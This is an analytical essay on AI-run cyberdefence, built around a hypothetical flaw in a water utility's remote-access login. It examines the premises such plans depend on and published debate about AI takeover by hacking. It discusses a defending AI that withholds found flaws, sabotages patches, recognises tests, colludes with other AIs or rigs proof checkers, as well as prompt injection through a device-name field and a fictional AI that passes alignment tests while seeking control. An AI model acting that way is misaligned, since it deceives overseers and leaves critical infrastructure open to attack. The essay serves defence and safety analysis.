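# AI-run cyberdefence as a safeguard, and its dependence on a trustworthy defending AI

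## What AI-run cyberdefence does and which kinds of failure matter

AI-run cyberdefence is the use of AI systems to find, repair and watch for weaknesses in computer systems on behalf of their owners. An AI that does this work is a defending AI. Companies already sell tools that do parts of it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human intervention, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's AI to look for flaws in widely used software. Plans for much more capable AI also include this work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, lists "rapid patching of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" among the ways to keep attackers who have powerful AI from doing severe harm.

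*Critical infrastructure*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this US legal term as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety. Drinking water is an example.

### A flaw in a water utility's software

In a hypothetical case, a town's water utility has a small day shift and one engineer on call at night. When a pump trips overnight, the engineer logs in from home with a remote-access program that a small software company sells to several hundred utilities. The login page has a field for the name of the engineer's device. The program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the name and copies it in without checking its length. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program records whether the password was correct. Anyone who sends a name of the right length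 and content can change that record and get in without a password.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software meant to remove the vulnerability.

Until a patch exists, the flaw is also a zero-day, though people use that word loosely. NIST defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, lists three common definitions of "zero day exploit". The broad sense of zero-day suits a defender best. It means a vulnerability that has no fix because those responsible for the software do not know of it or have not yet repaired it.

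Intruders have already disrupted water utilities by tampering with their controls. EPA and CISA's *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024), a fact sheet from the US environmental and cybersecurity agencies, describes hacktivists who reached the control screens of water systems, pushed set points (the target values for equipment) to the maximum, turned off alarms and changed passwords to lock the operators out. The utilities had to go back to manual operation.

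### Six steps, from finding the flaw to watching for its use

Work on this flaw has six steps: find, triage, patch, check, install and monitor. The first four happen at the software company and the last two at the utility, so the utility depends partly on an AI that it does not run and may not know about.

To find the flaw, the AI reads the program's source code and the history of changes to it. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* on Codex Security, a tool of this type, the tool copies the code into a temporary, isolated container, works out where outsiders can send data in and what the program assumes about them, and then looks for likely flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, describes two methods that the contest's systems used. One is fuzzing, in which software runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records which of them make it misbehave;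 language models help by writing better starting inputs. In the other, a language model reads the code, picks out suspicious places and writes inputs aimed at them. Both methods lead to a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real. Here it might be a 300-character device name that crashes the login page.

At this step the AI does not need to change anything outside its container. Its report goes to the software company's security engineers, who see only what the AI reports. In its guide to disclosure, CERT/CC considers a discovery only if it results in a report, which is reasonable for people who handle reports. But a defender has to worry about withheld findings, which are vulnerabilities that the defending AI has found and not reported.

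Triage means sorting reports by whether they are real and how serious they are. The company gets reports from outsiders as well as from its own AI, and some are worthless. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) uses "AI slop" for security reports that read fluently and look plausible but have no working evidence behind them. It cites Daniel Stenberg, founder of the file-transfer project curl, who complained that such submissions were disrupting his project's security work. The paper recommends treating any AI output as a hypothesis and testing it. An AI doing triage reads the report and the code, tries the claimed trigger in isolation, and changes the report's label and its place in the queue. Engineers read from the top of the queue, so an AI that can mark the login flaw as a duplicate or a minor fault can keep them from seeing it. Some of the systems that Zhang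 and colleagues studied accepted a report only when they could match it to a working input, which an engineer can rerun. Others asked a language model for a verdict, which an engineer can't check in that way.

The patch is short. It measures the name and refuses it if it is longer than 64 bytes. To write it, the AI reads the crash record, the input that triggered the crash and the surrounding code, then drafts a change and tests it. If the test fails, the AI uses the result to revise the change and tries again. OpenAI's tool only proposes the patch, and a developer decides whether to apply it. A company in a hurry could instead let the AI change the main copy of the code directly, and the developer might then see the change only afterwards or not at all.

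The AI then checks the patch by rebuilding the program, sending the 300-character name again, and running the company's ordinary tests to see that legitimate logins still work. Suppose the program also has a phone app, which delivers the device name through a second piece of code with the same fault. The recorded name came in through the web page, so every test passes and the phone route stays vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues had two people read the patches that survived their automated tests because such patches can still be wrong. The checking AI changes only a verdict, but the person who approves the release acts on that verdict and may look at little else. Adding a second AI as reviewer helps less if it runs on the same model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that reviewers which share a model with the agents they assess also share their blind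 spots.

Once the company publishes the patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but the utility is worse off for a while. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022) notes that the risk usually rises when a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to develop exploits for it. The utility may still have to test the patch or wait for a planned outage before installing it. An AI that helps with installation reads the list of the utility's machines, their software versions and the known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, a tool in limited preview, does this with read-only permissions and writes step-by-step instructions for an administrator to carry out. By default it runs with the account and permissions of the administrator who set it up, so a careless setup can give it more access than it needs. An AI that installs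 patches itself may need full administrator rights. The IT administrator sees its output, and the plant's operators should see it too if a restart will cut off their screens. NIST also points out that installing a patch can change existing security settings and so create a new vulnerability.

Monitoring is continuous, and it is the only step that can help against undiscovered flaws. The AI reads login records, network traffic and sometimes data from the plant. EPA and CISA advise utilities to log remote logins and watch for failed attempts and unusual times, which is repetitive work that suits a machine. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight partner agencies, concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. It places language models mostly on the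 office network, working on data from the plant, with simpler predictive models nearer the equipment. Its examples for the office side include threat detection and autonomous defence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) also covers agents for containment and recovery. Permissions therefore range from raising an alert to cutting a connection or isolating a machine. A 3 a.m. login from an unfamiliar address may be an intruder, or it may be an engineer on holiday trying to restart the town's pumps, and an AI that can cut the connection will decide which before any human looks. Staff see the AI's alerts and actions, but not what it let pass, unless somebody else also reads the logs.

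### Error, compromise, misuse and misalignment

A defending AI can fail the utility in four ways. The simplest is by making mistakes. It may overlook that the login code never checks the length of the username, or raise so many false alarms that tired operators ignore a real one.

An outsider can also compromise the AI, turning it against its operator. The outsider might poison the data the AI learned from, or use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the AI reads while working. In the water utility, the program writes the device name into the login record, which the monitoring AI reads, so an intruder can use the device name to tell the AI to treat the session as routine maintenance. CISA lists both prompt injection and the manipulation of data and models among the risks of putting AI into plants.

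In the third kind of failure, the operator misuses the AI. A manager at the software company tells it to leave certain flaws out of the reports and put them on a private list, to sell or use later. The AI is working properly and does as it is told, so making it more obedient would not help the utility. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that very capable AI aligned with human goals would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk.

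Finally, the AI may be misaligned, pursuing aims that its developers and operators did not intend. In this case, it finds the login flaw but does not report it, because access to several hundred water systems could be useful to it later. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, but they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that training has left behind as a kind of instinct, so misalignment need not involve anything like a conscious plot.

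Published schemes classify AI failures differently. Shah and colleagues separate misuse, misalignment and mistakes by whether the user, the AI or nobody has bad intent. Their scheme has no separate category for an outsider hijacking an AI, which a defender needs because the defending AI is an obvious first target. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, group unreliability and loss of control under "malfunctions", apart from malicious use. That grouping is awkward for judging a defence, because an AI that overlooks the login flaw and an AI that hides it have both malfunctioned but leave the utility in very different positions.

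### Why chosen failures are worse than random ones

Suppose the remote-access program contains 100 vulnerabilities, and the company repairs the 95 that the defending AI finds and reports. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 give an attacker control of the pumps, while the others allow lesser damage, such as crashing the login page.

If the AI misses flaws at random, each one has a 5 in 100 chance of surviving. The chance that none of the 10 dangerous flaws survives is

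(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58,

so more often than not the pumps are safe from this program. The attacker does not know which 5 flaws are left and has to search. If a search turns up each remaining flaw at the same steady rate, the first success now takes 20 times as long on average, because there are 5 flaws to hit instead of 100. Nine times out of ten it will be one of the lesser flaws.

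If the AI instead chooses which 5 flaws to leave, they are certain to be among the 10 that give control of the pumps, and nobody has to search for them because their locations are already known. If the operator misused the AI, the operator has the list. If an outsider compromised it, the outsider may have the list, or may only have named one flaw for the AI to leave. A misaligned AI has the list itself, and can use it if it can reach the utility's network or pass the information to someone who can. In all these cases the AI still scores 95 out of 100, the same as the honest AI.

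Real errors are less random than the calculation assumes. A model tends to miss the same sort of flaw repeatedly, so an attacker with access to that model can plant flaws in test code, see which ones it misses, and look for similar ones in the utility's software. This shortens the search considerably. But the attacker still has to find the flaws the model missed, and nobody has selected them for their usefulness to an attacker.

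The two kinds of failure also respond differently to extra checking. If a second scanner also misses 5 per cent of flaws, and its errors are random and independent of the first scanner's, the two together miss an average of 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 flaws out of 100. But if the first scanner is an AI that knows which 5 flaws the second will miss and leaves exactly those, the second scanner removes none of them. Shah and colleagues argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk of mistakes where there is no adversary. This reasoning does not cover compromise, misuse or misalignment, because each introduces an adversary.

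### Competence and intent

"Trustworthy" therefore has to cover both competence and intent. Competence is how well the AI finds and repairs flaws and detects attacks when its abilities are directed at defence. Intent is whether the AI, as actually run, uses those abilities to serve the owner of the defended system, even when nobody is checking or when an outsider or its own operator pushes it to do otherwise. Intent in this sense is a property of the whole arrangement, including the people, so a well-behaved model fails on intent if it is run by the manager with the private list.

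The obvious test is to plant 100 known flaws in some code and count how many the AI reports. If it reports 95, it can find at least 95 flaws of that kind, but it may still not report what it finds in the remote-access program next month. An AI under the manager's orders would pass, because the orders concern other code. So would an AI that an outsider has rigged to ignore a single file. A misaligned AI might pass because it recognises the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. A low score is ambiguous too, since the AI may have failed to find the flaws or chosen not to report them.

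A high score can even be bad news if the AI's intent is wrong, because an AI has to find nearly all the flaws before it can pick the best 5 to keep. Good intent does not help an AI that cannot read the login code properly.

Some of the AI's output requires little trust in its competence or intent. An engineer can confirm in a minute that the 300-character name crashes the login page. But a claim that the program has no further flaws comes with no such input to test, so an engineer who accepts it is relying on both the AI's competence and its intent.

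## Writing out what a plan assumes about its defending AI

A sentence such as "AI will secure our systems" combines several claims, and any of them can be false while the rest are true. For the water utility with the faulty login page, the sentence depends on five premises:

1. The AI can find the flaws.
2. The AI reports the flaws it finds.
3. The AI's fixes are sound: they remove the flaw and add no new one.
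4. The software's owners install the fixes before an attacker uses the flaws.
5. No stronger attacker has the same access. That is, nobody with better AI or an earlier start is examining the same software or controls the machines that the defence runs on.

The first four multiply. Suppose the remote-access program has 100 flaws. The AI finds 95 per cent of them, reports 99 per cent of what it finds, and repairs 90 per cent of the reported flaws properly, and the utilities install 80 per cent of the good fixes in time. The number of flaws closed is then

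100 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68.

An AI that found every flaw would raise this only to 71, while installing fixes promptly everywhere would raise it to 85. People most often support such a plan by citing a high score on a flaw-finding test, but that score is evidence for only one of the four factors.

The fifth premise affects how much harm the 32 open flaws do, and is not itself a share of the flaws. An attacker with weaker tools than the defender's may find only a few of them, but one with stronger tools may find them all, along with others that nobody on the defending side knew about.

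### Which premises concern intent

Premise 1 is about competence, while premise 2 is almost entirely about intent, because an AI that has found the login flaw can write a paragraph about it. If the AI has found the flaw but no report arrives, and the cause isn't a software fault or an overly strict filter, the AI, its operator or an outsider has withheld it.

Premise 3 involves both. If a patch fixes the web page but not the phone app, the omission may be an oversight or a choice, and the code looks the same either way. Some checks work in both cases, such as formal verification, which is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because it doesn't matter if they make things up. A small verified program rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try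 again.

Suppose the software company has a proof that no session can start by any route without the right password. It then doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the patch. It is also partly protected if premise 2 fails, because a withheld flaw that let people past the password would have made the proof impossible. Kleppmann says the remaining difficulty is the specification. If the engineers proved only that the web page refuses names longer than 64 bytes, the proof is valid but the phone route is still open. And if the AI drafted the specification, the company is relying on the AI's intent again.

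Premise 4 depends mostly on people and budgets, unless the AI installs the fixes itself or decides which utilities get them first. Premise 5 concerns only the outside world if the attackers are criminals. But if AI systems are among the possible attackers, the defending AI is one of them, and it has better access than any outsider because it has the source code and the unpublished reports, and may have administrator rights.

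### Attacks by people and attacks by the AI itself

Plans for AI-run cyberdefence respond to two threats. In the first, human attackers, such as a ransomware gang or a hostile state, use AI to help them attack. In the second, an AI attacks to pursue its own aims. A plan needs all five premises for both threats, but they take different forms for each.

| Premise | Enough against people who attack with AI | Enough against an AI that attacks |
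|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | A high average rate | A high rate in real use, whatever the test scores |
| 2. Reporting | A high average rate, unless the attackers have reached the AI or its operator | A report of every dangerous flaw |
| 3. Sound fixes | Checks that catch honest mistakes | Checks that catch sabotage |
| 4. Installation | Prompt installation at most sites | Prompt installation that the suspect AI can't block or alter |
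| 5. No stronger attacker | A lead in tools or time | Strong AIs that side with the defenders, or attackers' AIs that cannot reach the systems |

The second row makes the most difference. Suppose the defending AI withholds the login flaw for its own reasons. A ransomware gang that doesn't know this will find the flaw no easier to discover than any other the defence missed. The company can therefore measure how many flaws the AI reports without asking why it leaves others out. But if the attacker is the AI itself, it will use the flaw it withheld.

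### Buterin and Kokotajlo on a takeover by hacking

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is about the second threat. In it, a US company called OpenBrain builds superhuman AI and wrongly believes it has made the AI safe. In the worse of two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

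In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI becomes immensely powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He thinks other people's defences would improve too. For them to hold, local authorities must run physical security and not all be under Consensus-1's control, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control public information so fully that nobody bothers to resist.

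Buterin thinks computer security will end up strongly favouring the defender, whereas pessimists tend to treat the hacking condition as hopeless. He cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of well-secured code, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a survey he had an AI tool compile. He also points to better sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. His main argument is that an attacker will find plenty of bugs if it alone has a superintelligent bug-finder, but if such tools are "available out in the open", developers will run them on every change and find all the bugs before release.

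This covers premises 1 and 5. It would also make premise 4 easier to meet for new software, because a flaw fixed before release needs no patch later. The utility would still have to replace its current program.

Buterin accepts that some bugs would survive, either because human intentions are complicated and hard to pin down or because nobody spends much on code where security doesn't matter. He says neither reason applies when the question is whether an attacker can take over "the thing keeping us alive". But the first reason can still apply, because whether a 3 a.m. login from abroad should reach the town's pumps depends on what the utility wants, and writing better code can't settle that.

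As a fallback, he argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce code without such flaws, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario makes it. This is a good argument for premise 1, but it doesn't support premise 2. The most capable AIs in the scenario are misaligned, and they may not write flawless code for their victims even if they can. When Buterin discusses persuasion, he asks for AI that runs on people's own devices and is "explicitly loyal" to them. He doesn't ask for this loyalty from the AI that looks for bugs, so his argument about hacking leaves premise 2 implicit.

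Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied a day later by commenting on a copy of the essay. He singled out the demand for loyalty, noting that in the bad ending humanity never works out how to make AIs loyal to anyone. He agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare against any particular method of attack, but he doesn't expect such a rival to exist. He pictures the leading companies spending 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors, so that misaligned AIs develop nearly all the new technology and sabotage defences where this suits them.

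Kokotajlo also doubts that good cyberdefence would be enough. Even if France's power grid could withstand superintelligent hacking, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built with the combined industry of the US and China. This threat would remain even if all five premises were true.

The objection that bears most directly on premises 2 and 3 comes from Abram Demski, who commented under Kokotajlo's post that in the scenario all the defensive technology would come from AI, and all the best AIs are in one coalition. If a defence were going to block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. For the utility, this means an AI in the coalition could find and fix 99 flaws, earn everyone's gratitude, and write a slightly wrong patch for the hundredth.

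Tom Davidson, another commenter, wondered whether an AI could hold back like this without being detected. He proposed that OpenBrain ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts separately draw up their own 50. If the experts had a great idea the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo thought the AI could get around this quite easily. It could visibly fund all sorts of defensive projects, neglect only the ones that would stop it, and rely on people failing to agree that the gap was sinister.

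They then came closer to agreeing. Lukas Finnveden argued that the comparison would have a substantial effect if everyone at OpenBrain supported it. Kokotajlo called this fair and said he had been imagining leaders who trust the AI and a few junior employees who don't. Davidson thought the company was unlikely to go to so much trouble. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the people in charge would doubt their AI enough to check it.

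Davidson's comparison also suits project ideas better than individual flaws. Experts can notice that a list leaves out a good idea, but they would have to find the login flaw themselves to notice that the AI has left it out.

### A world with many AI developers

Buterin's essay already contained his best reply to this. He writes that defence is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread, partly through models that anyone can download, though he wouldn't speed up the most advanced AI just because the results are open. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He accepts that hostility to open models becomes riskier, and that it is dangerous to assume a single dominant AI is the only way forward.

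Having many developers makes premise 2 much easier to meet. Suppose five AIs from different developers examine the remote-access program. All of them can find the login flaw, and each has an even chance of being one that would hide it. If those chances are independent, all five hide it in 1 case out of 32. One honest AI is enough, and the company needn't know in advance which one is honest, because its engineers can check any report by trying the over-long device name that comes with it. Premise 3 benefits less, because the five AIs may offer five different patches and somebody still has to choose a sound one.

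But the AIs may not be independent. Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would be training AI with similar methods on similar data. If one shared quirk of training determines whether the five AIs hide the flaw, they all hide it in 1 case out of 2, and using five is no safer than using one.

The honest AI may also be too weak to find what the dishonest ones have found. Kokotajlo fears that aligned AIs six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that the extra work of aligning an AI would alone set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month gap is fine because building physical infrastructure and taking over would take years. His argument is more convincing for robot factories than for software, where an attacker can use a flaw the day it is found.

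Finally, the AIs may collude. Finnveden thinks several misaligned superintelligences with no aligned one among them would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't side with a human group instead. A single AI that sided with humans could expose all the others, and humans can back their promises with legal institutions, which an AI planning to seize power can't do. Finnveden supports trying to make such deals but doubts people would offer enough. He also expects that, at some level of AI ability, people couldn't tell which of the AIs accusing each other was right. This is less of a problem when an AI accuses others of withholding a flaw, because a working exploit proves the flaw exists, though not that the other AIs knew about it.

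Thane Ruthenis, in the same thread, was even more pessimistic. He argued that a superintelligence would rig any tools it gave people for checking up on it, even mathematical ones, by exploiting bugs in the proof checker or in how people understand the proof. Kleppmann calls it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a verified checker, but he is writing about language models that make mistakes, which is a milder test than an adversary looking for holes. Using a small checker that people wrote and examined beforehand would partly address the risk of bugs in the checker, but people could still misunderstand what the proof has proved.

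Buterin has kept to his position. According to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, he has since argued that AI-assisted formal verification will advance security. In a September 2026 post quoted by Crowdfund Insider, he is optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term and treats the transition as the main problem. His case now relies more on proofs, which reduce the need for premise 2. It still needs premise 5 to hold during the transition, when some attackers may have the new tools before most software benefits from them.

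### A plan that states the assumption

In July 2025, a week after Buterin's essay, otto.barten and Martin (2025) took up the same question for the Existential Risk Observatory in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They open by asking whether "intent-aligned defensive AI", meaning AI that does what the people controlling it want, can counter an AI capable of taking over. They sort defensive measures by the AI each requires: none, AI too weak to take over, or AI strong enough to take over. They write that measures requiring the strongest kind are possible only if that AI is reliably intent-aligned.

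The assumption is therefore explicit, so readers can more easily see how much their conclusion depends on it. They think the outcome is uncertain even with aligned defenders, partly because a defending AI has to obey the law and an attacking AI doesn't. If they are right, the utility's security contractor may lock an intruder out of the utility's own machines, but may have no right to enter the machine the attack comes from. A police AI could go further, but only after somebody had broken a law, and only in its own country.

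They also argue that if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. They call this the single domain theorem. It follows from the definition of "sufficient", so "theorem" overstates it, but it is a useful warning against adding up partial successes. They estimate that attackers currently have a moderate advantage in cybersecurity, though they describe this estimate as speculative.

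Intent alignment doesn't rule out misuse such as the manager's private list of flaws, so an aligned AI with a dishonest owner still fails premise 2. The post partly addresses this problem by considering owners who want their AI to take over.

Its worked example also relies on the assumption more than once. A logistics AI, LogiCore-7, passes its alignment tests while secretly seeking more control of its network. It plants copies of itself and breaks into warehouse control systems. Separate monitoring tools detect odd traffic and unusual use of computing power, AI advisers help the staff interpret the alerts, and the staff isolate the system. This outcome depends on the monitoring tools and the advisers being trustworthy. But LogiCore-7 had passed the best tests available, so the staff would need some other reason to trust the AIs that caught it.

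### Policy plans aimed at human attackers

OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, deals with the first threat. Its attackers are "malicious actors", meaning criminals and states that use AI to phish, write malware and search for targets. The word "trusted" appears throughout, but it describes the users. Under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, people and organisations get more capable and less restricted models as they pass stricter vetting and accept more monitoring. OpenAI lists water utilities among the organisations too small to run such models themselves, and intends to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. A utility would then rely on the model, its developer and an intermediary.

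OpenAI states premise 5 in the plan. It thinks AI with strong hacking abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide, and it wants democratic countries to turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage for defenders. It also acknowledges the problem behind premise 4, listing outdated systems and inconsistent patching among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. It says it is confident that AI can shift the balance towards defence, but gives no measurements to support this.

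The plan includes no premise about the model's own intent, and most of its purpose doesn't require one. If the aim is to make life harder for ransomware gangs, a model that reports most of what it finds is useful, whatever the reason for the omissions. But OpenAI also uses its own technology internally to find vulnerabilities and identify suspicious network activity, alongside controls against theft and insider threats. If anyone relies on that work to contain OpenAI's own models as well, the plan needs premise 2 in its strict form, which is only implied.

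OpenAI has so far kept people between the model and the software. In *Patch the Planet*, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits work full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. They have identified hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches, with many more still going through disclosure. Some of what they built, such as fuzzing set-ups and larger test suites, can keep checking the code without anyone having to rely on a model's output.

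The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published two proposals in August 2025 that are also about human attackers. *Operation Patchlight* (2025) proposes a $2.4 billion, three-year programme to find and fix flaws in open-source code with AI, and to give the people who defend hospitals and power plants an always-on AI assistant. IFP takes premise 4 seriously. It cites an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment, and the assistant is meant largely to speed this up by suggesting the edits a new patch requires. The programme would also pay people to inspect vulnerabilities and patches by hand, which gives premise 3 some support that doesn't depend on the AI.

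IFP first wants to drive low-end attackers out of the market by making attacks more expensive, which does not require assuming that the defending AI has no aims of its own. But the assistant would work through email, chat and code repositories at thousands of sites. If a few models ran all of the assistants, the programme would give those models the kind of access that matters when the threat is AI itself. A government that adopted the programme to protect against criminals would then need an additional argument about the assistants' intent before relying on them to protect against AI.

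IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) depends less on premises 1 and 2 than the other plans do. It proposes spending about $100 million to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust with AI by 2030. Rust is a programming language whose rules prevent most memory-handling errors, which account for an estimated 70 per cent of vulnerabilities in code written in the older languages C and C++. The utility's login flaw is a memory error. In ordinary Rust, an over-long device name might crash the program, but it couldn't overwrite the record of whether the password was correct. The AI doesn't have to find or report this flaw, because Rust prevents this whole class of error. Programmers can switch off some of Rust's protections in marked blocks, so reviewers would have to check those closely.

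The plan then depends mostly on premise 3. The translated program has to do what the original did, and IFP proposes automated checks for this, followed by a review by security and Rust experts with AI assistance. A translation that passes will also reproduce any mistake in the original's logic, such as a rule that accepts an expired password. IFP admits that automated tests may not be enough, but is encouraged by research suggesting that AI models are better at judging work than at producing it. That research is more reassuring about honest mistakes than about sabotage, since a model that is good at judging code is also good at predicting what the judges will miss. IFP discusses the AI's reliability but not its intent. The plan mostly doesn't need premise 2 for memory flaws, but it implicitly assumes good intent for everything else the AI might slip into the new code.

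The estimate of the benefits also assumes human attackers. IFP expects savings of about $2 billion, partly because it assumes that attackers exploit around 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities. That may be a reasonable rate for people with limited time and many targets, but it can't be used to predict what an AI would do if it had read all 100 million lines while translating them and kept its own list of vulnerabilities.

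## Testing the argument that AI favours defenders

Buterin's optimism and OpenAI's confidence both depend on AI helping defenders more than attackers. Defence-dominance is the claim that, at equal skill and spending, defenders gain more than attackers do.

The argument for a defenders' advantage starts from the fact that a program is a finite piece of text, so it has a finite number of flaws. The company that wrote the water utility's remote-access program can search it before anyone else has a copy, which is why Buterin expects developers to catch the bugs before release. Once the company has repaired the login flaw and the utilities have installed the repair, no attacker can use that flaw, including those who would have found it next year. Attackers gain nothing as lasting, because a flaw they find is useful only until the defenders repair it. If AI makes searching much easier, the company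 should be able to find almost all the flaws.

### How the balance changes as both sides search more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They ask how many zero-days an attacker can expect to hold when both sides search the same software. N is the total number of flaws, A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's effort, in units that each find one flaw on average. They make three simplifying assumptions:

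- The flaws one side finds are unrelated to the flaws the other side finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the search.
- Each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until no flaws remain.

The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws. The defender misses a share (N − min(N, D)) / N of all the flaws, and since the two searches are unrelated, it misses the same share of the attacker's finds. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is therefore

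min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. At one unit of effort each, the attacker finds one flaw, which the defender has probably missed, so the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. At five units each, the attacker finds five flaws and the defender has missed half of them on average, which gives 2.5. The figure falls back to 0.9 at nine units each and to zero at ten. Increasing both sides' effort equally therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

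The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. If the defender has found five of the 10 flaws, an attacker needs two units of effort to expect one zero-day. This rises to five units if the defender has found eight, and if the defender has found nine, the attacker has to find all 10.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An attacker can walk through the gap in a half-built wall, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good. The comparison also indicates that the argument would fail where a defender can't get close to full coverage. In missile defence, they doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky around a ship with interceptors, and some interceptors miss, so more missiles on both sides would mean more hits on the ship. Software favours the defender in the long run only if the defender can find nearly every vulnerability.

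They also use the formula to answer an older argument by Eric Rescorla, who claimed that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so repairing those flaws hardly affects attackers. Under the formula, this is true when defenders find very few flaws. In a program with 1,000 flaws, a defender who finds 10 takes away only 1 per cent of the flaws the attacker has, but one who finds 900 takes away 90 per cent.

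Better AI tools act like extra effort on both sides, so on this reasoning they would help attackers at first and defenders once the tools are good enough. The formula doesn't show which part of the curve the world is on. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, which could help defenders sooner. If both sides ran the same tool and it found the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who made no more effort than the defender would never get a zero-day.

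The formula's definition of the defender assumes honesty. Garfinkel and Dafoe define the defender as everyone with an interest in patching the software, and any flaw the defender finds stops counting as a zero-day. An AI that finds the login flaw and hides it has no interest in patching it, so it falls outside this definition even though it does the defender's searching.

### Whether the search ever finishes

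*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who tests and repairs in repeated rounds. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as planted instructions, so it applies directly to the utility's monitoring AI. The proof requires that every unrepaired flaw have at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round, that the defender repair each reported flaw by the next round, and that later updates not undo earlier repairs. It would also work for any fixed list of software flaws that met these conditions.

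Under these conditions the defender eventually closes all N flaws. If the minimum chance of discovery is ε, the probability that any flaw remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 flaws and a 5 per cent chance per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 per cent sure that none is left.

The result is weaker if the list of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because an AI system accepts longer and longer inputs. The defender still deals with each attack eventually, but at every moment there may be an attack it has not yet dealt with, and attackers need only one.

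The guarantee also fails if the AI withholds a single finding. If the AI does all the searching and will never report the login flaw, the people who make repairs have no chance of learning about it, even after another thousand rounds with the same AI. The discovery condition therefore fails for that flaw.

### Schneier's version and his doubts about it

The security technologist Bruce Schneier was an early supporter of the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), he called AI the most promising technology he had seen for bringing defence level with offence, but warned that many of his details were probably wrong. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), he argues that tools for finding flaws are more useful to defenders than to attackers, because a defender who finds a flaw can patch it and deny it to attackers "forever". He expects developers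 to use these tools as they write software, which he thinks would favour the defender for new programs.

He is less sure about existing software. Much old software has no security team, and owners can't update some of it. He also doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching requires a wider understanding of the program and more testing. AI may not become good at writing secure code, and he wrote in April 2026 that quickly generated programs were generally full of vulnerabilities. It is also unclear how many subtle flaws exist and whether AI can find them.

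Economies of scale could favour either defenders or attackers. If defenders share what they find, one discovery protects everyone who uses the software. But attackers already benefit from scale, because a flaw in a widely used program lets them into many organisations at once.

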